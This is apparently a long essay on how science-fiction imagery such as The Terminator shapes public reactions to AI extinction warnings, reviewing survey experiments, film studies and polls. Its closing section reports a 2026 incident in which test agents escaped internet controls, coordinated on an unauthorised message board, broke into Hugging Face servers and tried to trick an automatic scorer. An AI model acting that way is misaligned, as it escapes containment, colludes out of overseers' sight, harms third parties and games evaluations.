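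The film spread widely online, and specialists argued over it. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies autonomous weapons, responded in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that somebody could build small armed drones, but he doubted that governments would mass-produce them to kill civilians, and he thought defenders could find ways to stop them. Russell and three colleagues at the institute replied in the same magazine. The dispute was about production, defences and treaties, and calling the film science fiction could not settle any of these. The film seems to have got at least the experts to discuss its claim. But it was about weapons that people control, a danger much easier to film than a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

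The best-known case of a film reaching someone in power is *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023). Its villain, the Entity, is a rogue AI without a body that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. When President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the Associated Press reported that he had watched the film at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before, he now saw "plenty more to worry about".

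Reed's remark doesn't establish that the film produced the executive order, though people sometimes retell it that way. Biden's administration had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022, and Biden had joined a White House meeting with the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened. According to the same report, he had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices. The film night also made a good story for a reporter, so Reed had little reason to play down its influence. At most, the film made an existing worry more vivid. That is enough to support the view that familiar films give audiences a way in, but it is only one case, and Biden had a staff of experts to answer his questions.

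This film also does better than *The Terminator* on the point critics complain about most, because its villain is software throughout. But a picture editor would probably still illustrate it with a shot of Tom Cruise.

### Whether to argue from likeness at all

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, dislikes most analogies about AI risk, and he listed skluug's "AI risk is like Terminator!" as an example. He accepts that a speaker can use an analogy to explain a new concept or show an audience how they see things, but he objects that people mistake analogies for evidence. *The Terminator* can illustrate what it would mean for an AI to turn on its makers, but it isn't evidence that one will.

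Barnett adds that speakers choose comparisons that suit them. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever, which also has a nature of its own despite being raised by people, but isn't frightening. In his view, such comparisons can give people a detailed but false picture of how AI works, even if the speaker never asserts it. He expects AI systems to grow up inside human society, with people inspecting them and selecting them to be useful, though he grants that plenty could still go wrong.

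The objection applies to part of skluug's case. Barnett allows using the film to help a listener understand the claim. But skluug also says that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might happen, which starts to treat the plot's popularity as evidence. Writers have other reasons to like a hostile machine, such as the need for a villain.

Giving up analogies would be difficult because, as some of Barnett's readers replied, most people need something concrete to hold on to. One reader proposed that speakers offer a rival analogy alongside their preferred one and explain where AI falls between the two. On that advice, Piper and skluug should each have mentioned both the cyborg's network and the cigarette company. *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon, electricity, an alien and a slave, and argues that people probably couldn't conduct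 the debate without them. It also cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on measures like those of public health. Most of the second group still chose tougher policing, but by a smaller majority.

Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, explains why films in particular keep coming up. He was responding to a cryptographer's complaint that half of the AI safety community had seen *Terminator* too many times. People judge an unfamiliar problem by the examples that come to mind most easily, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. History has examples of most problems but almost none of a new technology ending the world, so people are as likely to reach for a story as for a fact. Drezner pointed out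 that experts do this too. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" compared the field to risky experiments on viruses, but it also mentioned *Jurassic Park*. Drezner was surprised that people don't fall back on *The Terminator* more often.

Drezner explains the habit but does not recommend it. The shortcut that brings a film to mind also brings its robots, and he notes research by Carpenter and Kevin Young on how fictional references prepare an audience to interpret events in a particular way. Their survey experiment on killer robots is one of the few direct tests. Still, if Drezner is right, listeners have probably already made the comparison, and a speaker can only choose whether to comment on it. His account also implies that the films should lose some of their influence as real AI incidents accumulate, because people will then have events to recall.

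### What advocates choose for themselves

Some people who warn of AI catastrophe refer to fiction in words rather than pictures. Dario Amodei used a line from HAL as a heading in 2026, and Bengio refers readers to a film about a defence computer that, like HAL, is mostly a voice.

Advocates who design their own pictures can leave films out. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published as a website in April 2025, describes month by month how a race between companies and countries could end with AI killing almost everyone. In the worst ending, the AI kills people with biological weapons. Beside the text, a panel that changes as the reader scrolls shows the number of AI copies at work and ratings of their skill at tasks such as hacking. The panel suits a danger that comes from software, and it shows the early stages that Paul Christiano wanted people to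 notice. The website is only one example of what campaigners publish, though, and it was written for readers already willing to work through a long forecast.

A chart of AI copies means little to someone who has never heard the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. The stranger Yglesias describes would need a conversation about that claim first, and the stranger himself brought up *The Terminator*.

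## Does a link to science fiction change what people believe?

Piper and skluug disagree about audiences, and so far most of the evidence has come from what speakers remember of their own conversations. Survey experiments can provide better evidence. A reference to science fiction should lower belief in a warning if Piper is right, and raise it if the sceptics are right. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes a similar suspicion from Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, in which he wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. A reference could also draw more attention to a warning without changing how many people believe it.

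The most direct tests concern autonomous weapons and the campaigners' name for them.

### "Killer robots" against military jargon

In 2013 Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov, varying the wording of two questions. A writer at Forbes had accused campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons of "scare tactics", and she saw that this accusation made sense only if the phrase "killer robots" frightened people more than a neutral one. The first question asked how people felt about letting machines choose targets. Half read dry military language about weapons, and half read about "lethal robots", which sounds more like soldiers than equipment. The second asked whether they supported the campaign for a ban, using "autonomous weapons" for half and "killer robots" for the other half.

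The survey's wording made almost no difference, with results varying between versions only within the margin of error. Carpenter reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* that 55 per cent opposed the weapons, nearly 40 per cent strongly, and 53 per cent supported the campaign. She concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots are scary, whatever they are called.

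A reader of Carpenter's post on Duck of Minerva raised the opposite worry, that the label would bring Terminator-like images to mind and that people who wanted to belittle the issue would use them. Carpenter answered that she had wanted to test both ideas and that the label had little effect either way. She added that campaigners had told her they chose it mainly to engage the media, and that this seemed to have worked. If so, the label drew more attention with little change in belief, although she measured only belief.

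Her test could easily have missed a small effect. With 500 people in each group and opinion split near the middle, a gap of about six percentage points can arise by chance. A real gap would need to be about nine points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A label that changed the mind of one reader in thirty would matter for a newspaper with a million readers, but this survey would probably have missed it.

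### Asking about the films first

Carpenter and Kevin Young went further in a 2018 paper, which they summarised on Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and television series, several of them about killer robots, such as *The Terminator*, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. Those who answered before presumably had the films in mind when they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also compared the label "killer robots" with neutral wording.

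Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and the difference was larger when the film questions came first. This increase appeared only among the most devoted fans. Young and Carpenter call the effect "strong" but give no figure in their summary.

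The two results on the label may come from the same survey. Both are based on 1,000 American respondents, and Young and Carpenter mention "an earlier exploratory analysis" that found the same thing, so they may have reanalysed the 2013 answers with better methods.

People chose how much science fiction to watch, so the link between watching it and opposing the weapons could run either way. A person who distrusts machines may simply enjoy films in which machines turn nasty. Other surveys have also linked science-fiction viewing to greater support for AI, gene editing and robotic space probes, so fans are not generally afraid of technology. The order of the questions was random, so the larger gap in the reminded half is better evidence that a reminder affects people who know the genre well. But this finding concerns a small subgroup, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will find an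 effect in one of them by luck.

The experiment cannot answer Scharre's question, because he was imagining a world without the films. Young and Carpenter compared Americans who had just thought about the films with Americans who had not, and both groups had grown up with the films. A reminder should have no effect if the films have no influence. It should also have no effect if the films influenced nearly everyone long ago.

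Young and Carpenter prefer the simpler reading, partly because few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. In Carpenter's first analysis of such answers, the most common objection was that machines cannot match human judgement of a situation. One undecided respondent, however, wrote that the idea sounded like "the terminator in real life". Active-duty troops, who have better sources of information about war than films, were more opposed than civilians. But people do not always know what has shaped their opinions, so the scarcity of films in their explanations is only moderate evidence.

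Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, found that wording can change opinions on these weapons. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he reported that support rose when he presented them as more necessary. Carpenter thought his survey was biased because every scenario he added favoured the weapons. She wrote in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that he would have been the first to protest if she had described weapons that "turned on their masters" before asking people's opinions. But both accept that his scenarios changed the answers. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, other American experiments also suggest that support depends on the context, though many of them used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval.

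So people's views changed with the purpose of the weapons but not with Carpenter's name for them. If the same is true of AI warnings, explaining how the catastrophe would happen will matter more than a passing reference to Skynet. A picture at the top of the page could have a greater effect than either, since readers see it before the words.

### Rebellion and *The Hunger Games*

Fiction can change people's opinions when they read or watch it rather than just being reminded of it. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments on stories about oppressive societies. In the first, they recruited 272 adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One group read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, a second did the same with *Divergent*, and a third got no story. Everyone then used a slider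 to rate several actions against an unjust government from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable."

Across all three experiments, people who had read and watched *The Hunger Games* rated armed rebellion 27 out of 100 on average, compared with 20 among people who had seen nothing. For violent protest, the averages were 27 and 21. Ratings of civil disobedience, which most people already accepted, did not change. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which test only for a change in the predicted direction and so make it easier for a result to count as significant.

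The stories in the first experiment moved people's average position on the slider by about 8 percentage points towards saying that radical acts could be justifiable, though most people stayed well towards the "never" end. *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, which the researchers later published in The Critical Flame, inaccurately describes this as people becoming 8 percentage points "more likely to say" that such acts could be justifiable.

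In their own Good Authority article, Jones and Paris describe the second and third experiments, which tested other explanations on college-age people. One group watched equally violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no oppressive government, and became no more willing to justify violence than people who watched nothing. Another group read news reports and watched footage of real protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, with tear gas and bloody injuries. This also had little effect, and less than the fictional rebellion did.

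The third experiment is the weakest. Its *Hunger Games* group scored 5 points higher than the group with no media on both armed rebellion and violent protest, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size. Jones and Paris found a clearer difference when they compared the fiction with the Thai news.

Even so, their results fit poorly with Piper's account, in which readers recognise a film and then discount whatever comes with it. The participants knew that *The Hunger Games* was invented, and it still affected their judgement of real politics. But they were judging whether rebellion can be right, and nobody asked them whether their own country was about to become like the one in the story. A film can persuade people that something would be justified or terrible without persuading them that it will happen, and the dispute over AI warnings is largely about whether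 a catastrophe will happen.

Jones and Paris also limit their claim to stories about totalitarian rule. They expect stories of social collapse, such as zombie stories, to affect people differently. The Terminator films have both a ruined world and a brave resistance, so it isn't obvious which prediction applies to them.

In Jones and Paris's online appendix, people who already knew *The Hunger Games* were more willing to justify violence to begin with, but the passage and the clips had no reliably greater effect on them than on newcomers. In Young and Carpenter's survey, only devoted fans were affected. The most likely explanation is that Jones and Paris supplied the story, while Young and Carpenter only reminded people of it. A still of the metal skull is closer to a reminder, so its effect should depend on how much of the film a reader remembers, but this is a guess because neither team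 tested a still.

### What people learn from a story about the future

Two laboratory findings bear on whether science fiction helps people understand something or makes them file it under fantasy. They point in different directions.

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief and the service robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* has journalists and an inventor of a time machine but no robot. Students who watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea afterwards of what a humanoid robot is. Students with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. The pattern held two weeks later.

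This supports the view that a film can help people start to understand an unfamiliar subject. But the sample was tiny, the robot was friendly, and the students watched a 90-minute story. A film can also give viewers a clear but inaccurate idea, as *The Terminator* may do with hostile AI.

Appel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rapp and colleagues, who put information into stories and then quizzed readers about the real world. Readers used information from stories with a fantastic setting, but less than from stories with an ordinary one. Appel and colleagues suggest that a fantasy or science-fiction setting may make it easier to keep fiction separate from real knowledge. This is the closest experimental evidence to Piper's complaint. If a metal skull makes a news story feel like fantasy, readers may keep its contents separate too. However, Rapp's readers got their information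 from the fiction itself, while a newspaper reader gets a factual article with a fictional picture added.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

The nearest precedent is *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a film about a danger that scientists were already warning of. In it, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and causes extreme weather around the world, followed by a new ice age. People argued about the film's effect before they had seen it. According to *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Polenz, 2004), many environmental activists and public agencies expected it to win support for their cause, while many climate scientists were sceptical and some expected a backlash. The argument closely resembles the one between skluug and Piper, and several teams of researchers tested it.

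Lowe and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, gave a two-part questionnaire to 300 people at screenings of *The Day After Tomorrow* in Norwich, England, soon after its release, and invited them to discussion groups a month later. Viewers became significantly more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many said they felt strongly motivated to act. But their belief that climate change would cause extreme events fell, and they had difficulty separating the science from the drama.

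Reusswig and colleagues found similar results in six German cities. Viewers thought climate change was less likely after seeing the film than before. They did not become fatalistic, and they were more willing to act or to demand that politicians act.

So the activists and the worried scientists were both partly right. The film made people more concerned about the danger but less convinced that it would happen as shown. Both effects are possible because concern depends on how bad something would be and how vividly people imagine it, as well as on how likely they think it is. Someone can leave the cinema thinking that an ice age next year is absurd but that the climate is still worth worrying about.

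For AI warnings, this means that asking whether people take them seriously is too vague. A survey about *The Day After Tomorrow* might have found that the film helped the cause if it asked only about worry, and that it did harm if it asked only about probability. A picture of the Terminator could also frighten a reader while making the forecast seem sillier, and that reader's reaction would support both Piper and the sceptics.

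Anthony Leiserowitz ran the American study. In his proposal, reproduced by Grantome, he predicted that the film would change how likely and how severe people thought the effects of climate change would be, and would lead them to expect sudden catastrophe instead of gradual warming. He planned national surveys before, during and after the film's run. The State of SIE, a guide to films and other entertainment with a social purpose, reports that he found changes in the beliefs and behaviour of people who had seen it. People already worried about the climate had more reason to buy a ticket, which weakens any comparison between those who went and those who stayed at home.

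The Norwich and German studies partly avoid that problem by measuring change in the viewers themselves. But all their respondents had chosen to see a disaster film, and Lowe and colleagues qualify the effect they claim with "at least in the short term". The film also made a specific claim that viewers could reject, since newspapers widely quoted scientists explaining that an ice age would not arrive that fast. A reader who doubts the cyborg has no agreed scientific account of an AI catastrophe to turn to instead.

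### Which results carry over to a picture beside a warning

Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, which used no pictures, are the only ones here that dealt with AI catastrophe.

| Study | What people saw or read | What the researchers measured | About extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | Words: "killer robots" or neutral terms | Support for the weapons and for a ban | No |
| Young and Carpenter | Words, and questions about films | Opinion of autonomous weapons | No |
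| Jones and Paris | A passage from a novel and film clips | Whether violence against a government is justified | No |
| Appel and colleagues | A whole film | Clarity about humanoid robots and willingness to use one | No |
| Lowe and colleagues | A whole film | Concern, perceived likelihood, motivation | No, climate catastrophe |
| Reusswig and colleagues | A whole film | Perceived probability, willingness to act | No, climate catastrophe |
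| Leiserowitz | A whole film | Perceived risk and behaviour | No, climate catastrophe |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines and opening texts | Belief in AI catastrophe and concern about other harms | Yes |

None of these researchers varied a still picture, which is what the argument over newspapers is about.

The climate result probably applies best to pictures of AI. Two teams in different countries found the same split between concern and belief among viewers of a film that exaggerated a real warning, as people accuse the Terminator pictures of doing. This suggests that a link to a spectacular film can make a forecast somewhat less credible. It doesn't show that one photograph can do so, since the viewers had watched a whole film about an ice age before they answered.

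Carpenter's results are good evidence against the strongest sceptical claim, that a scary label is enough to create fear where there was none. They are weaker evidence about extinction warnings. By 2013 armed drones were in the news, and most Americans already had an opinion on whether machines should choose whom to kill. Many readers of an extinction warning have no settled opinion and find the claim bizarre, so a link to science fiction could change their beliefs more, in either direction.

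The most relevant result in Jones and Paris may be that the *Fast and Furious* clips, which were violent but had no political story, did not change political judgements. A stock image of an anonymous robot with a gun may likewise do very little, while the skull may do more because it reminds viewers of a whole plot. But a thumbnail might only ever work as decoration, in which case neither picture would change what people believe.

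Tests of extinction warnings themselves usually measure the effect of a whole item. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, for instance, raised belief in the danger without a picture of a monster. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has surveyed people before and after they saw items about the danger. This method can show that an item changes minds, but it cannot show what the picture contributed, because everyone sees the same picture with the same words. People may also change their answers simply because they were asked the same question twice.

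Bode and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers know relatively little about whether AI stories influence what different publics think, and that studies of opinion on autonomous weapons generally look at one country at a time. Most of those countries are Western. A picture of a red-eyed robot skull may mean something different to people who grew up with other stories about robots.

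### An experiment that would decide the matter

The researchers would write one news story, in which a named scientist warns of extinction and explains in a few paragraphs how a software agent could cause it. A computer would randomly give each participant one of four versions with the same text. One would have a still of the metal skull from *The Terminator*, another a stock image of an unfamiliar armed robot, another a photograph of computers or of people working on AI, and the last no picture. The researchers would use several pictures of each kind so that the result did not depend on one unusual picture.

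Comparing the skull with the stock robot would isolate the effect of the film. Piper's account requires readers to recognise a fiction, so the skull should lower belief more than a robot nobody has seen before. If both lower belief equally, the cause is the pictures' menace or silliness rather than the film. The photograph of computers or people is needed because any picture can catch the eye, and without that comparison nobody could tell whether a difference came from science fiction or from having an illustration.

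A skull may attract different readers than a photograph of an office, so comparing the beliefs of only those who clicked would mix up the picture's effect on belief with its effect on who reads the story. The researchers could divide the participants into two groups. One group would see a page of headlines with small pictures, read whatever they liked, and then answer the questions whether or not they had opened the warning. Their answers would show the picture's effect in practice, including on people who only see the thumbnail. Everyone in the other group would read the warning, so any difference in belief between the versions would have to come from the picture.

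Participants would first describe in their own words how the danger would come about, because questions that mentioned robots or hacking would influence their answers. Assistants who did not know which picture each person had seen would sort the answers into categories such as robots, software and human misuse. The Future of Life Institute's complaint would be right if the skull picture made more people name robots, even if belief in the danger did not change.

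Participants would then answer separate questions about how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how worried they feel, because the climate film moved worry and perceived likelihood in opposite directions. They would also say how seriously people should take the scientist, whose standing could fall without any change in belief.

Given Young and Carpenter's result, the researchers should ask about films at the end of the study or in a separate survey some weeks earlier. Asking at the start would make the group that sees no picture think of science fiction, which the researchers had left out for that group. They should also ask in advance whether participants have heard the warning before, since an average over everyone could hide a large effect on newcomers.

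The sample would have to be much bigger than Carpenter's. When about half of the people in a group agree with a statement, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between groups requires roughly 4 divided by the square of that difference in each group. A difference of ten percentage points (0.1) requires about 400 people per group. Five points requires about 1,600 per group, or 6,400 for the four versions, and three points requires more than 4,400 per group. These figures cover only the half of the experiment in which everyone reads the story, and comparing several pairs of pictures would raise them slightly. Hoes and Gilardi recruited well over 6,400 people across their three experiments, so a test for a five-point effect is feasible.

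If the experiment found no gap, the researchers could conclude that a picture does not change many minds in a single reading, but not that forty years of such pictures have had no effect. A follow-up after two weeks, like the one Appel and colleagues used, would at least show whether people remembered the robot but forgot the argument.

Paid participants also click differently from people scrolling through the news on a phone. A newspaper could measure how its own readers behave by publishing the same warning with different pictures for different visitors and counting how many opened each version. To learn whether the pictures changed what people believe, it would then have to persuade some of those visitors to answer questions about AI catastrophe.

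## What people picture when they imagine AI going wrong

Readers already have ideas about dangerous AI before they see a metal skull in a newspaper. To find out what those ideas are and how far people believe them, Vicsek and Pinter (2026), of Corvinus University of Budapest, report interviews with 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in *Envisioning AI futures*. Half the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and half, with different students, between October 2024 and February 2025. Vicsek and Pinter wanted people without expert knowledge, so they excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

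The interviewers first asked the students what they associated with AI and robotics. They then asked each student to describe a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely, and in a separate part of the interview asked what the student actually expected. A person can describe a robot war in detail but think it will never happen, so a survey that asked only about fears would not show what people expect.

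### The first image

For many students, the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. Others named *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*, a television series of mostly dark stories about technology. Vicsek and Pinter don't give a figure for "many", but they estimate that about a third used a film or series as shorthand, expecting the interviewer to fill in the rest. Asked to describe a distant bad future, one student said, "Like the Matrix!" Another described flames, people running away and a civil war between humans and robots, then added that it was probably from some movie whose title he didn't know.

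Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One student said that he had never seen *The Terminator* "and even I am influenced by it". This supports skluug's premise that a stranger already knows the story, even one who avoids the genre.

Some of the films they mentioned had no killer robots. One student feared a world like that of *WALL-E*, in which machines do everything and people sit at home feeling useless. Others talked about dictatorship by machines or people becoming alienated.

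The interviewers also nudged students towards robots. In an exchange Vicsek and Pinter quote, the interviewer asks about "a very negative future to which robots and artificial intelligence contribute". Someone who hears both words will naturally put a robot in the answer. The interviews are therefore good evidence that films give people a plot, but weaker evidence that people who hear only "AI" think of a robot.

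### What they expected

Only two students considered science fiction highly realistic, and only six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought the stories contained some truth, "terribly amplified", as one put it. They accepted that people might lose control of machines or come to depend on them too much, but dismissed the uprisings as conflict a film needs to attract an audience. The student who had answered "Like the Matrix!" said that on reflection she didn't think it would happen like that, but the film was still the first image that came to mind.

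When students did think that something like the worst scenarios could happen, they typically put it 100 to 200 years away. They found it much easier to believe in a future where robots help around the house.

In British research on biotechnology that Vicsek and Pinter cite, Kitzinger similarly found that most people did not treat science-fiction films as a simple guide to what would happen. So the habit of using films to think through an issue without believing them is probably not limited to Budapest students or to AI.

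A few students found the films' portrayal of AI so negative that they became more positive about AI themselves. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect.

### The imagination gap

The students described bad futures far more fully than good ones. Vicsek and Pinter call this the "AI futures imagination gap". Asked for a very good future, one student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country more secure. Others imagined smart homes, or robots that did the washing-up. These were mostly small improvements on the present, whereas the bad futures had wars, tyrants and ruined cities. Students rarely took a good future from a film, and when they did, they sometimes took it from the pleasant opening before the plot goes wrong.

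More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some said the good one was easier, which Vicsek and Pinter suspect was wishful thinking. One of them said he found it easier to imagine because he thought it more likely and wanted it to happen.

Vicsek and Pinter attribute the gap to a shortage of hopeful stories, but the interviews don't rule out the simpler explanation that disaster is easier to describe. A war needs only two sides and a battle, while a good society needs many things to go right at once, and people disagree about which things. A comparison with people who grew up without these films would help separate the two explanations, but they would be hard to find.

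To close the gap, Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. They also mention the Future of Life Institute's contests for stories about a plausible and good world in 2045. Readers who can picture a good outcome might more easily see what a warning says people would lose, though the Budapest study did not test this.

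### After ChatGPT

Many students in the earlier interviews had never used anything they considered real AI. Several had tried only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't count, so science fiction was often their main source of ideas. Many students in the later interviews had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and based more of their expectations on that experience. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and whether AI would make fair decisions. The earlier students often assumed AI would not produce real art for a long time, if ever, but that assumption had largely disappeared by 2024.

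After using the new chatbots, some students found the films' fears more plausible because the chatbots already conversed fluently, while others thought the chatbots showed how much the films exaggerate. Students in both periods still turned to science fiction when asked to describe the worst future. Familiarity with chatbots seems to have changed what students expected more than what they could imagine.

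These results partly support Drezner's account, which implies that the films should lose influence as people have more real events to recall. But the later students had also seen two years of AI news, including the extinction warnings of 2023, so the interviews can't show how much of the change came from using ChatGPT.

Vicsek and Pinter worry that vivid but distant dangers leave people with less to say about biased algorithms, job losses and misinformation. Their later interviews with students suggest that the effect is limited, since the students raised these subjects themselves. Hoes and Gilardi also found no reliable drop in concern about immediate harms among people who had just read about extinction.

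### What the words "artificial intelligence" bring to mind

People mention robots far less often in surveys that ask about AI without asking for a disaster. In *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a tracker survey for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, people typed one word for how they felt about artificial intelligence. The most common answer in the summer of 2024 was "scary", from 444 of the 3,225 people who gave a usable answer, followed by "worried" and "unsure". Only 103 people, about 3 per cent, answered "robot", down from 228 in 2022 and 151 in 2023, even though the 2024 survey interviewed more people.

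DSIT suggests that the public's idea of AI may have become less sensationalist and more realistic as more people used chatbots. That is plausible, but the question was about feelings, and "robot" isn't a feeling. Someone who pictures the Terminator and dislikes it would probably type "scary", an answer that became more common over the same two years. The decline in "robot" answers therefore doesn't show that fewer people have that image of AI.

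American evidence shows the opposite trend. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) analyses how nearly 12,000 Americans completed the sentence "AI is like…" between May 2023 and August 2024. About 10 per cent compared it to a tool such as a calculator, 10 per cent to a brain, 9 per cent to a search engine and 8 per cent to a robot. The share who chose a robot rose over the period, while comparisons to computers and search engines fell.

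One of those respondents described an embodied robot "as in science fiction, like the Terminator". But when Cheng and colleagues used software to score the warmth of each answer's wording, the robot comparisons were fairly warm on average. Comparisons to assistants, teachers and friends also became more common. Some people who said "robot" may therefore have meant a helpful machine that talks. Respondents were also explaining how AI works, not how it made them feel, so it is hard to compare the American rise with the British fall.

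In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans to describe AI as they would to a friend. The largest group, 132 people, described a system that analyses information and makes predictions. Another 81 described a human-like companion, 76 a force that would disrupt jobs and society, and 41 an assistant that saves time. Robots did not form a separate group. The most common words combined to describe AI as "a human-like computer capable of learning", which does not necessarily have a body.

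These same people feared AI getting out of control. So a person can worry about losing control of AI while thinking of it mainly as software. People think first of software when they explain what AI is, but of robots when asked to describe the worst future that AI and robots could bring.

### What polls ask about extinction

Polls show how many people fear extinction but show little about how they think it would happen. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Sixteen per cent picked "Robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 55 per cent for nuclear war, 34 for climate change, 26 for a pandemic and 22 for an asteroid. Because YouGov put robots and AI in one option, the results don't distinguish people who fear the Terminator from people who fear a software agent.

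The list also separates dangers that overlap in the warnings. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry that people will turn AI into a weapon or lose control of it, and AI could make biological weapons easier to create. A respondent who expected an AI-designed virus could reasonably have ticked "a pandemic".

Direct questions produce much higher figures. YouGov (2025) found that in June, 43 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, up from 37 per cent in March. Some of the gap between 43 and 16 per cent comes from the wording. An earlier YouGov poll found that people were more likely to report concern about extinction when the question named a possible cause.

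People can believe AI is dangerous without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters by the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. People could think extinction likely but leave AI off their list because they expect the disaster in a century or two, as the Budapest students did, because they think nothing can be done about it, or because they answer polls without much thought.

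When pollsters ask about more specific fears, respondents often choose ones that don't involve an attack. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. UKAuthority reports that in the 2023 wave of the British tracker, 45 per cent feared for people's jobs and 34 per cent feared that humans would lose control of AI. Of these answers, losing control is the closest to a claim about catastrophic AI risk, but it doesn't show whether people imagine a robot that disobeys orders or a program that nobody can shut down.

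### Correcting the wrong part of the film

Piper expects people who think of the film to dismiss the warning. Most of the Budapest students thought of a film and did not dismiss the underlying worry, so the association alone does not make people treat the subject as fantasy. Similarly, in Young and Carpenter's experiment, a reminder of films barely changed most people's opinions of autonomous weapons. But the students were discussing films and the future in general, not deciding whether to believe a named scientist who said that everyone might die within ten years.

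A weaker version of Piper's worry is still plausible. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. They infer this from the students who reacted against the films, but didn't observe anyone rejecting a warning for that reason. The much more common response was to place the danger a century or more away, whereas Geoffrey Hinton was talking about a decade when he alarmed the presenter of *Newsnight*. Postponing the danger could do nearly as much harm to a warning.

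The students knew that films exaggerate, and they corrected for this by imagining a smaller, later disaster. People who warn of extinction would instead keep the film's death toll and drop its robot army. A reader who corrects the film as the students did could worry about badly behaved machines in the twenty-second century, and so misunderstand the warning without finding it ridiculous.

This gives some support to the complaint that the pictures show the wrong danger, because the students already had images of flames, uprisings and machine dictators to fill in whatever a warning leaves out.

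It is unclear how far the Budapest results apply to other readers. The students were young, educated and from one city, and age seems to matter. In the earlier YouGov poll, 60 per cent of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The students were also talking to an interviewer, and a person who says that films are exaggerated may still feel uneasy at a red-eyed skull on a phone.

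The interviewers did not show the students any news pictures, so the study doesn't show how much the press contributed to what they imagined. One student who doesn't watch science fiction said she knew about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet. She didn't mention the news, though people seldom remember where they first saw a picture as common as the Terminator's skull.

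## How the July 2026 break-in by AI agents was pictured and described

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit security flaws. The agents, which were software and not robots, got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and traded messages on an unauthorised board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards did most of this, and no human directed it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account written for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, after six days on OpenAI's premises. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack, most often to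 learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

### "Skynet Day"

OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in on 21 July. On 26 July the Associated Press published an article by Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr, which ABC11 ran as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). They begin by saying that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, "did warn us". They write that Skynet was pure speculation in 1984 but now looks more like a forecast of the break-in.

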